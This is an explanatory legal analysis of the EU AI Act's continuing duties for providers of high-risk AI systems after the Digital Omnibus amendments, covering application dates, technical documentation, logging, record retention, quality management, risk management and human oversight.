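# Supervisory duties of AI developers under high-risk regulation and where they remain undefined

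## The high-risk rules, the parties they bind and the dates they apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, leaves most systems alone, and puts its heaviest demands on systems it calls high-risk, which employers, banks, hospitals or police forces may use only under certain conditions. After the sale, the company that developed a high-risk system must keep monitoring its performance, keep records, report serious incidents to a public authority and correct faults. Lawmakers changed and postponed these rules before they began to apply, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

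Software that ranks job applications is a typical high-risk system. Suppose one company develops such a program and sells it to several hundred employers, who feed in CVs and get back shortlists. After a year, the program starts to rank applicants over fifty lower than it used to, because new applications differ from those on which the company trained it. An employer with thirty vacancies a year is unlikely to see a pattern, and rejected applicants see only their own rejections. The developer could see it if it collected results from its customers, but it makes none of the hiring decisions. The AI Act puts the duty to notice such changes mainly on the developer and gives employers a lesser duty to monitor the system and pass on what they find. The Act only partly settles how closely the developer must look, at which data, and what it must do about a finding.

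### The product-safety model

The Act borrows its structure from EU law on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers first set requirements. For high-risk AI, these are in Chapter III, Section 2 and cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. A conformity assessment before the sale is the process of demonstrating that the system meets them. After the sale, public authorities monitor the market and can order changes or a withdrawal.

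The developer of a CV-ranking program carries out the assessment itself. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, according to recital 43 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus. The first employer may therefore start using the program before anyone outside the company has examined it. The model also suits AI less well than toys, because a toy leaves the factory in its final state, whereas the Act's definition of an AI system allows for systems that adapt after deployment. Even a program that never changes can perform worse when the people it judges change. Much of the protection therefore depends on what happens after release.

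The continuing duties are in ten articles: risk management (Article 9), technical documentation (11), logging (12), human oversight (14), quality management (17), keeping documents (18), keeping logs (19), corrective action (20), post-market monitoring (72) and reporting serious incidents (73).

### The parties and the two routes to high-risk status

Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the Act's word for the developer. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, a provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then supplies it to others or puts it to use under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A retailer that pays a contractor to build a hiring tool and then runs it under the retailer's own name is therefore a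 provider. The definition applies wherever the company is based, so a California company that sells the tool in the EU is also a provider.

The employer that buys the tool is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Each member state designates a market surveillance authority to supervise AI systems, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, takes its place for some systems. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model, meaning one able to do many different tasks, if the system's provider or another company in the same group developed that model. If a large AI company sold a CV-ranking tool built on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise it. A small firm that rented the same model for the same purpose would answer to a national authority.

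One of Article 6's two routes to high-risk status depends on how a system is used. Annex III lists the relevant fields, such as biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Recruitment software falls under employment. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system, and an authority can overrule it. Systems that profile individuals, as programs that score applicants normally do, cannot use this exemption.

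An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Software that reads scans for a hospital can be high-risk in this way, as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component by excluding software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act applies directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. Only a few of its articles apply to products in Section B, which covers sectors such as aviation and, since July 2026, machinery. Each sector's own legislation is to apply the requirements to those manufacturers.

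### The present dates and the reasons for the delay

The high-risk rules in Chapter III will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the rules were delayed by sixteen months for Annex III systems and a year for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the main milestones completed by August 2028.

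According to Recital 40 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the reasons were that technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were all late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. About a year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

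The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules apply a set period after it decided that enough standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a working document, contains the slides with which the Commission explained this plan to national delegations in December 2025. The final law kept the two dates but no longer made the timing depend on a Commission decision.

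Caroli questioned the case for delay in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, finding it odd to simplify a law that applied only in part, on the assumption that it would not work. The Commission's own slides for the delegations lend this some support, since they state that standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. Still, a provider without standards has to work out for itself what counts as an adequate monitoring system, and would have had to defend the result before an authority that did not yet exist in many countries. The delay is easier to defend as an admission that public bodies were behind schedule than as relief for companies.

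### Systems already on the market

The dates also determine which systems are exempt. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Recital 39 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus explains that this test applies to the "type and model" rather than to each unit. If the provider lawfully sold or supplied at least one unit before the date, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment.

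If the developer of the CV-ranking program signs up its first employer on 1 December 2027, it can sell the same design to new employers for years with no duty under the Act to monitor it, while a competitor that launches a day later has every duty. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the cut-off for existing systems moved together with the deadlines. Anything launched during the extra sixteen months of the postponement can therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely.

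It is harder to tell how long software can stay exempt. The terms "unit", "type" and "model" suit lifts and X-ray machines, but a program that runs on the developer's own servers has no obvious units, and its developer may revise it every few weeks. The recital refers at one point to a design that "remains unchanged" and a few lines later to a "significant change", so it is unclear how a modest retraining would be treated. The article uses the word "significant", and a recital cannot override an article, so small updates probably do not end the exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the test as whether the provider has "substantially modified" the system. That wording is close to "substantial modification", which the Act defines separately and uses elsewhere, but Article 111(2) does not say that the two tests are the same.

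A provider that discovers a bias in an exempt system in 2029 may be able to correct it only by redesigning the system, which would bring the system under the whole AI Act. The Act therefore gives the provider a reason to hesitate before correcting the bias, although discrimination and data protection law still apply in the meantime.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The Act does not say whether a recruitment tool intended for any employer counts as "intended to be used by public authorities" if both a supermarket chain and a ministry use it. AI components of the EU's own large databases for borders, migration and policing must comply by 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

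### Whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply

The postponement has also left it unclear when the two most important duties after release, monitoring and incident reporting, start to apply. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, with exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Chapter III, Sections 1, 2 and 3, which contain eight of the ten articles on continuing duties. The other two, Articles 72 and 73, are in Chapter IX. In the consolidated wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the only article of that chapter with its own date is Article 78, on confidentiality. Read literally, the Act has required providers to monitor their systems and report serious incidents since August 2026.

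Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, reads the law literally. It lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 and describes the duties as brought forward for Annex I products. This reading reflects a change in the wording of Article 113. The 2024 version delayed the product route "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" until August 2027, which was broad enough to include Articles 72 and 73. The new version omits that phrase. Another Digital Policy Alert entry applies the duty to keep logs from the later dates of December 2027 and August 2028. If both entries are right, the maker of an AI medical device must report serious incidents now but need not keep the logs that might explain them until August 2028.

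The Commission took the opposite view while the Omnibus was still a proposal. Delegations had asked how the delay would affect rules elsewhere in the Act, such as Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the slides in the Council of the European Union's working document, Article 6 does not apply while Section 1 of Chapter III does not apply, so no system counts as high-risk. Duties outside the three sections "may already apply" but have no practical effect, because nobody is yet subject to them. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page of Latvia's central bank, dates incident reporting from December 2027 and August 2028, which matches the Commission's view, but gives no argument for those dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October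 2026, is compatible with either view. It states that most of the Act has been in force since August 2026 and that "all rules for high-risk AI" will be in force by August 2028.

Much in the text supports the Commission. The definitions in Article 3 do not include "high-risk AI system", and only Article 6 fixes the term's meaning. Article 72, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* reproduces, requires monitoring that lets the provider evaluate "continuous compliance" with Chapter III, Section 2, but no provider has to comply with that section until December 2027. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which lawmakers also postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the plan, a deadline that makes more sense if the duty starts in December 2027 than if it started in 2026. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to write equivalents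 of Articles 72 and 73 into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, expressly to match the start of the high-risk rules.

The Omnibus itself weakens the argument that nothing is high-risk yet. Its new Article 4a permits providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. According to recital 9, the permission is available early so that these providers can prepare for the coming rules. Lawmakers evidently thought that "providers of high-risk AI systems" already existed. The effect on the argument is limited because a second paragraph of Article 4a gives a similar permission to providers of other systems, but the article still shows that the term can have a use before Article 6 applies.

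Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion more strongly and does not depend on Article 6. It exempts older systems from "this Regulation", which means the whole Act, not only Chapter III. Every recruitment tool on sale today went on the market before 2 December 2027. The Act applies to such a tool only if its design changes significantly on or after that date, which cannot have happened yet. So even if the tool is already high-risk, there is no duty to monitor it in 2026. For tools that public authorities use, the deadline is 2030. The literal reading would also mean that a law meant to delay the high-risk rules brought forward incident reporting for medical devices by a year, to six days after the law entered into force.

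Most likely, neither article binds anyone before December 2027. But slides about a proposal and a central bank's web page do not bind a court, and the delegations knew of the question and left the wording unchanged. A sentence in the Commission's guidance on Article 73 would remove most of the doubt. The Commission had published only a draft of that guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable in the summer of 2026.

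## Technical documentation, logs and quality management

Whichever date applies, a provider has to begin its paperwork before the first sale. It needs a technical file that describes the system, a logging function inside the system, and written procedures for the staff who look after both. The AI Act specifies the file's contents in some detail and lists the subjects the procedures must cover, but it barely specifies what the logs must contain.

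### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and must contain enough information for authorities and outside assessment bodies to check this. It is not public, and an authority that wants to see it sends the provider a reasoned request under Article 21. For a CV-ranking program, that authority may be the first outside the company to read the documentation.

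Annex IV, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, sets out the minimum contents of the technical documentation under nine headings. The provider must describe the system and its purpose, how it was developed, what it can and cannot do, why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate, how risks are managed, what has changed over the system's life and how performance will be evaluated after release. The provider must also list the standards it applied and attach its declaration of conformity. Some entries are exact, such as the requirement that test reports be dated and signed by the person responsible. Others leave important choices open. The documentation must give the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, but the annex does not name the groups. A developer that tested its system by sex and nationality may have no figures for age, and an inspector would then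 have no baseline for measuring a later decline in accuracy for applicants over fifty.

Neither Article 11 nor recital 71 specifies how often technical documentation must be updated, though the recital states that it should stay current throughout the system's lifetime. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the recital and turns the Act into a questionnaire for developers of hiring software. The questionnaire asks the developer to record each version and its relation to earlier ones, and to work out which parts of the documentation are affected if the Commission amends Annex IV, as Article 11(3) allows.

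A developer that retrains its model every month could revise the file every month, at each major release or once a year. Test results from a model that customers no longer use cannot show that the present model complies, so the developer must revise the file at the latest when a change to the system makes a statement in it untrue. The duty is less clear when the developer changes nothing but the applicants change, which makes the accuracy figures out of date. Annex IV requires the file to cover only relevant changes "made by the provider". But the annex is a minimum, and Article 11 requires the whole file to be up to date, so the better reading is that the developer must test again and replace the figures, although the Act does not specify how soon.

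### Event logs

The file describes the system in general, while logs record what it did on a particular day. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring in daily use. The degree of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". For most systems, the Act does not list the events to be logged or specify a format or level of detail.

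One developer of a CV-ranking program might log the time of each ranking and any error messages. Another might log, for every application, the version of the model, the data it read, the score and whether the recruiter overrode it. Both programs record events automatically, but only the second log would help anyone discover that scores for older applicants had fallen, and only if it included their age or a proxy such as graduation year. The first log probably fails Article 12 because it is of little use for monitoring. Between the two, the developer has to decide for itself how much to record, and every extra field is more personal data to protect and justify.

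Lawmakers were more specific about remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people at a distance by comparing, say, their faces with a database. Article 12(3) requires these logs to contain at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

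If a police force runs such a system on the cameras at a railway station, an inspector can use the log to check when the system was on and which watchlist it used, look at the image that produced a match, and question the officers who confirmed it. The general logging duty guarantees none of this. Even the specified log need not include the software version or the similarity score. It can also omit searches that found nobody, so an inspector could examine false matches but not missed ones. There is a good reason for this omission, since recording those searches would mean storing the faces of passers-by. The Act has no similar list for hiring software, though one could have required the model version, the score and the name of the recruiter who made the decision.

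The lack of a list matters more for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act specifies no log of an agent's session. It also quotes a voluntary standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Under that standard, the log of a security-critical action that an agent takes on its own initiative should record who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome.

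A log can also satisfy the wording of Article 12 but be useless for judging a decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can support a legal finding only if it shows what kind of event took place and how it relates to other events. Suppose a hiring log contains a score of 41 and, an hour later, a rejection. Nobody can tell from these entries whether the recruiter relied on the score or even saw it. The paper finds that Article 14, on human oversight, gives a stronger basis than Article 12 for recording the link between the score and the rejection, because without that link a company cannot use its records to show that effective oversight was possible. It does not claim that Article 12 requires the link.

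Developers of compliance tools have also had trouble with Article 12, which covers logging. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that only four of the tools it examined covered the article, and that coverage of risk classification was better. Such difficulties are common in software regulation. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review by Kosenkov and colleagues in which 255 studies reported some challenge with compliance, and 96 of them named the abstractness of the rules. One possible source of the missing detail is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches it to the logging duty, but providers are not required to follow it.

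### How long files and logs last, and who controls the logs

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each member state decides how these documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. Because the ten years run from the start of sales, Article 18 alone would let a provider discard the file while employers still rely on the system, unless a later version counts as a new system. The article also does not expressly require the provider to keep superseded versions of the file. A careful developer would archive every version, because one that overwrites the file at each update may have only the list of relevant changes required by Annex IV to show an inspector who asks in 2032 what it knew in 2029.

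The retention period for logs is much shorter. Under Article 19, the provider must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the Act does not define control. If employers use the CV-ranking program through a browser and it runs on the developer's servers, the developer plainly controls the logs. If each employer installs the program on its own servers, the logs are stored there too, and Article 26(6) gives the employer the same duty with the same minimum. The developer must still build the logging function and, where relevant, explain in the instructions how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

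Many real arrangements fall between these two. A developer may have remote access to a customer's server for maintenance, receive error reports every night, or hold a contractual right to request copies. It is uncertain whether any of these amounts to control. Article 21(2) uses the same phrase to limit an authority's right to obtain logs from the provider. A developer that moves its program onto customers' servers may therefore have no duty to keep the logs or to give them to an authority. An authority that suspects a pattern across several hundred employers would then have to collect the logs from each of them.

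When someone runs an AI agent privately on their own computer, possibly nobody has to keep its logs. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records for AI agents, argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider, and that someone who runs an agent on their own hardware is provider, deployer and overseer at once. Legally, however, a company that sold the agent remains its provider, though Article 19 does not require it to keep logs it does not control. The private user is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so Article 26 does not require them to keep the logs either. The gap is narrow, since most of the uses in Annex III are by organisations.

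The difference between keeping the technical file for ten years and the logs for six months matters more, because discrimination often comes to light late. Suppose an employer rejects a 56-year-old applicant in March 2028, and an equality body discovers in autumn 2029 that the program has been marking down older people. If six months was an appropriate period, the developer could lawfully have deleted the March logs in September 2028. The technical file would still exist, with the design choices and pre-release test results, but it would not show what the program did with this applicant's CV, and a court could not order the developer to disclose logs that no longer exist.

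The six-month retention period is only a minimum, and an appropriate period for hiring software should arguably last at least as long as a rejected applicant has to bring a claim. Data protection law, however, limits how long a company may keep personal data. A provider could reduce the conflict by deleting individual entries and keeping monthly statistics by age group, but the Act does not require this. Annex IV requires a description of the monitoring system but does not mention the results. The European Union's Digital Omnibus empowered the AI Office to order a company to retain data and documents, but only for systems the office supervises, and such an order cannot recover records that have already been deleted.

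The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. These should cover the contents of the technical documentation and the logs, as well as the deployer's duty to keep logs. The provider's duty to keep logs, in Article 19, is not on the list, although guidance on the almost identical wording in Article 26 would be hard to disregard.

### The quality management system

Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions that ensure compliance with the Act. These must cover at least thirteen aspects, including a strategy for compliance, the management of modifications, design control, testing, data management, risk management, post-market monitoring, incident reporting, record-keeping and resources. In most cases the Act names the subject and leaves the procedure to the provider, although the planned European standard EN 18286 is meant to supply more detail.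 For example, the provider must specify how often it will test the system before, during and after development, but it chooses the frequency, so weekly or yearly bias checks could both fit the wording.

The last of the thirteen aspects is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for the other twelve. The article does not require a named compliance officer, a responsible board member, particular qualifications or any independence from the sales and engineering departments. A small developer could make its head of engineering responsible for everything, so that the same person would decide to retrain the model, judge whether the retrained model was safe and sign the test report.

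The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, companies that follow the code must define and allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Even so, the report found that this allocation needed more clarification than the code's other measures on responsibility, and added a detailed checklist. The single sentence in Article 17 is unlikely to lead companies to similar arrangements if even four named responsibilities need a checklist.

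Who checks the quality management system depends on the product. Under the amended Article 43, the assessment of an AI medical device must cover the maker's quality management system, usually with an outside body involved, while the developer of a CV-ranking program assesses its own system. Banks and other financial institutions largely satisfy Article 17 by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, but they still need the Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

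### Lighter rules for smaller companies

The 2024 version of the Act already gave some relief to small companies. The Digital Omnibus widened this relief and extended part of it to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises under the EU's definition but with fewer than 750 staff. Financial limits also apply to both categories.

| Relief | Small and medium-sized (under 250 staff) | Small mid-caps (under 750 staff) |
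|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for the technical file | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some quality management elements | Yes, without partner or linked companies | No |
| Fines limited to the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices |

Before the amendment, only microenterprises could use simplified quality management. The condition about partner and linked companies can exclude a start-up in which a larger company holds a substantial stake. Proportionality is also limited, because every provider must keep the degree of rigour needed for its systems to comply. None of the relief shortens the retention periods or reduces what a system must log.

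Two of these concessions depend on documents from the Commission, for which the Omnibus sets no deadline. The Commission must write guidelines on which elements of quality management a small company may simplify, and produce the simplified form for the technical file. A company that wants to simplify its file must use that form, so until the form exists the company has to prepare for the full Annex IV or wait. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), which reports on a German-based research project at a start-up, found that the form was still missing in spring 2026 and that the company hesitated to write documentation it might have to restructure. Once the form exists, outside assessment bodies must accept it, but the Act imposes no equivalent duty on market surveillance authorities, which may ask a small company for more.

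### How well existing documentation meets Annex IV

No study has yet measured a representative set of Annex IV files. The duty to prepare them does not apply yet, and the files will be confidential. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, which derives legal requirements from a system's documents, evaluated its tool on two open-source systems. Researchers have therefore mostly studied model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

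*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% bias, often superficially, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's outputs. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, so even a diligent inspector would struggle to compare them.

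Studies with larger samples found less complete documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated machine-readable inventories for Hugging Face models and found technical limitations documented in 16.74% of them and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76%. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that Kapitsaki studied 11,682 popular dataset cards and found that 3.47% described the source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. The gap between Mamirov and colleagues' 60% and Kapitsaki's 7% is at least partly due to method, since Mamirov and colleagues counted brief mentions in a small sample of models, while Kapitsaki looked for dedicated sections about data. In all three studies, developers documented risks and limits much less often than they documented technical features in Mamirov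 and colleagues' sample.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also searched more than four million cards, a million discussions and over 70 million records of changes for references to the AI Act, and found only about 1,500 relevant records. In the cards that mentioned the Act, the writers mostly claimed compliance or assigned responsibility, often to the user, without explaining how anyone had complied. These figures are weak evidence about future technical files because many of the models are hobby or research projects, a model is only one part of a high-risk system, and a company may know far more than it publishes. Still, the figures suggest that many developers who build on public models will have to find out for themselves much of the information Annex IV requires.

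The usual templates for software documentation will not help developers much. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *RAD-AI*, asked six experienced practitioners to score how well such templates accommodate Annex IV, with up to two points for each of ten categories. The widely used template arc42 averaged 7.3 out of 20. C4, a method for drawing software architecture, averaged 5.2 and had no place for data governance, risk management or human oversight. Larsen and Moghaddam's own extended version of arc42 scored 18.5, but this result is weakly supported because only six people rated the template and its designers ran the study. The low scores for the existing templates are more believable, because those templates were designed for conventional software. All the scores measure whether a template has room for the required information, not whether a completed file would satisfy an authority.

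Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos provide the closest view of a company preparing to meet the Act's requirements. Jarvers was the start-up's AI governance officer as well as a researcher, which gave the study unusual access but limited its independence. The company's products are not high-risk, and it was preparing voluntarily. In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes sorting fourteen of the Act's requirements by impact and effort. They rated logging as worthwhile because it would help them trace faults that customers reported, and two developers then installed a logging tool in about 32 working hours. The tool identified the customer organisation but not the individual user. That would be a legal defect in a biometric identification system, which must record who verified a match, but not necessarily in other systems.

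The team rated technical documentation as high effort and low impact. Drawing the architecture diagrams, one small part of Annex IV, took about eight hours, and the developers judged the documentation's value beyond compliance to be "negligible". Their main worry was the continuing work of keeping it current. The engineers had their own reason to maintain the logs but not the documentation, though one start-up cannot represent the industry.

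## Risk management and human oversight

Article 9 sets out the risk management process that the provider must describe in the technical file. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. The two duties depend on each other, because a provider that cannot eliminate a risk through design will often rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes.

### The Article 9 cycle

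In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs for the system's whole life. For the developer of a CV-ranking program, one round would look roughly like this:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the program as intended. Lower scores for older applicants would be one.
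2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening a CV.
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in the monitoring data once employers use the program.
4. Choose measures. The developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, and then give employers information and, where appropriate, training.
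5. Test the program against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and start again.

The measures in step 4 must address the risks identified in step 1, but the article does not mention risks that monitoring reveals in step 3. Taken alone, this wording would let a developer evaluate a newly discovered bias without acting on it, although the bias would then be a "known" risk that the next round must address. The article requires "regular" review but does not specify when the next round is due. It requires testing before release but does not expressly require any afterwards.

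Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This protects a developer from being responsible for everything an employer does wrong. Taken literally, it also excludes any risk that the provider cannot reasonably reduce by these means, however serious. A court would probably resist that reading, because the provider must also consider the system's "overall residual risk".

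### When a risk is acceptable

Under Article 9(5), a developer may stop adding tests and safeguards when the risk remaining from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement or how much risk is acceptable. In practice, the developer of a CV-ranking program, for example, makes the judgement itself, and an authority can dispute it only later.

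*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), an analysis of the draft Act, suggested defining acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". Under this definition, a company cannot simply apply its own appetite for risk. But the definition includes no way to find out what society accepts, and employers and older applicants would probably disagree about how many unfair rejections a faster hiring process is worth.

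The Commission's stricter 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable, citing the history of medical devices. In 2010, the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. The standard's later European version excluded economic considerations. An industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk, and one consultancy advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

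Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, like the one courts use in negligence cases. The developer would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the system's usefulness. They suggested a British formula, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may forgo a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

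They also considered objections to their own view. Judges find such trade-offs hard, engineers have less authority to make them, and a company has a commercial interest in deciding that a precaution costs too much. A strict rule at least warns companies against cutting corners. They replied that even a strict rule has to limit the precautions it requires, and that the limit would be current industry practice or whatever a technical committee wrote into a standard. They preferred that the trade-offs be weighed openly, with doubts resolved in favour of caution and with regulators and affected groups helping to set the criteria.

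For the final text of Article 9, lawmakers took the words "technically feasible" from Parliament's draft and the limit to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate from the Council's. They left out Parliament's phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and its reference to consulting experts and outside stakeholders. On its own, "technically feasible" would not let a developer refuse an effective redesign merely because it is expensive. But the measures need only be "appropriate and targeted", and the article also calls for an "appropriate balance" in implementing them, so developers can take cost into account. Reasonableness therefore fits the final text better than the strict reading does, but the article lacks the outside involvement that Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought would make such judgements legitimate.

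The draft European standard also leaves the acceptable level of risk to providers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that the European standards bodies released for comment in May 2026, requires a provider to establish objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines the state of the art by what people in the field generally accept as good practice, so industry habits could still set the limit. An annex offers guidance on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only informative. The German comment period ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards institute.

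### Weighing one harm against another

A developer must estimate a risk before it can judge whether the risk is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each mean several things, and that the Commission has not presented a method for calculating risk.

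Suppose the CV-ranking program has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly marking down an applicant because of age. That looks negligible for a single application, but if employers run 500,000 applications through the program in a year, the error will happen about fifty times, and the chance of at least one error is close to 100%. The Act does not specify which of these figures counts as the probability.

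A developer may also find no cases because it has not looked for them. If it estimates probability only from observed cases, it will then put the probability at zero and conclude that there is no risk, which rewards it for collecting little data. Starting from a prior estimate and adjusting it as data arrive avoids a zero estimate, but the developer then has to choose the prior. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing the method that gives the most convenient answer "risk hacking", and they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

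There is no common unit for measuring the severity of harms. Courts sometimes assign a monetary value to a violated right, as when an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But the Commission stated in its impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues think a developer can still rank harms by severity without assigning a monetary value to each.

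The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each harm and add up the results. On an invented scale, a harm of severity 1,000 with a 1% probability then counts the same as a harm of severity 20 with a 50% probability, since both come to 10. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead puts severity first, because it bans some practices however unlikely the harm and lists others as high-risk for the severity of their effects. This is good evidence of how lawmakers sorted systems into categories, but weaker evidence of how to interpret Article 9, which applies after the sorting and does not rank severity and probability.

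Putting severity first would also not settle a conflict between two grave harms. Software that reads scans might find more tumours if it also used patients' genetic and psychiatric records. Fewer patients would die of undetected cancer, but far more would lose control of their most private information. Article 9 requires the software's maker to consider both risks but provides no rule for trading one against the other. The draft standards do not rank them either. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft on logging, uses the risk standard's definition of harm, which lists injury to health alongside "interference with fundamental rights".

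### What Article 14 requires people to be able to do

Human oversight is meant especially for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it, either by building in oversight measures, by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For a CV-ranking program, the developer provides the screen and the override function, and the employer provides a trained recruiter with enough time to use them.

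Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable these people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
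- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The second ability requires only that the overseer can stay aware of the tendency, not that they are free of it, so a developer might argue that a warning on the screen is enough. It is also hard to prove that a particular overseer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that such proof requires knowing the correct outcome. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it cannot tell from the results whether the recruiter was right to accept a low score.

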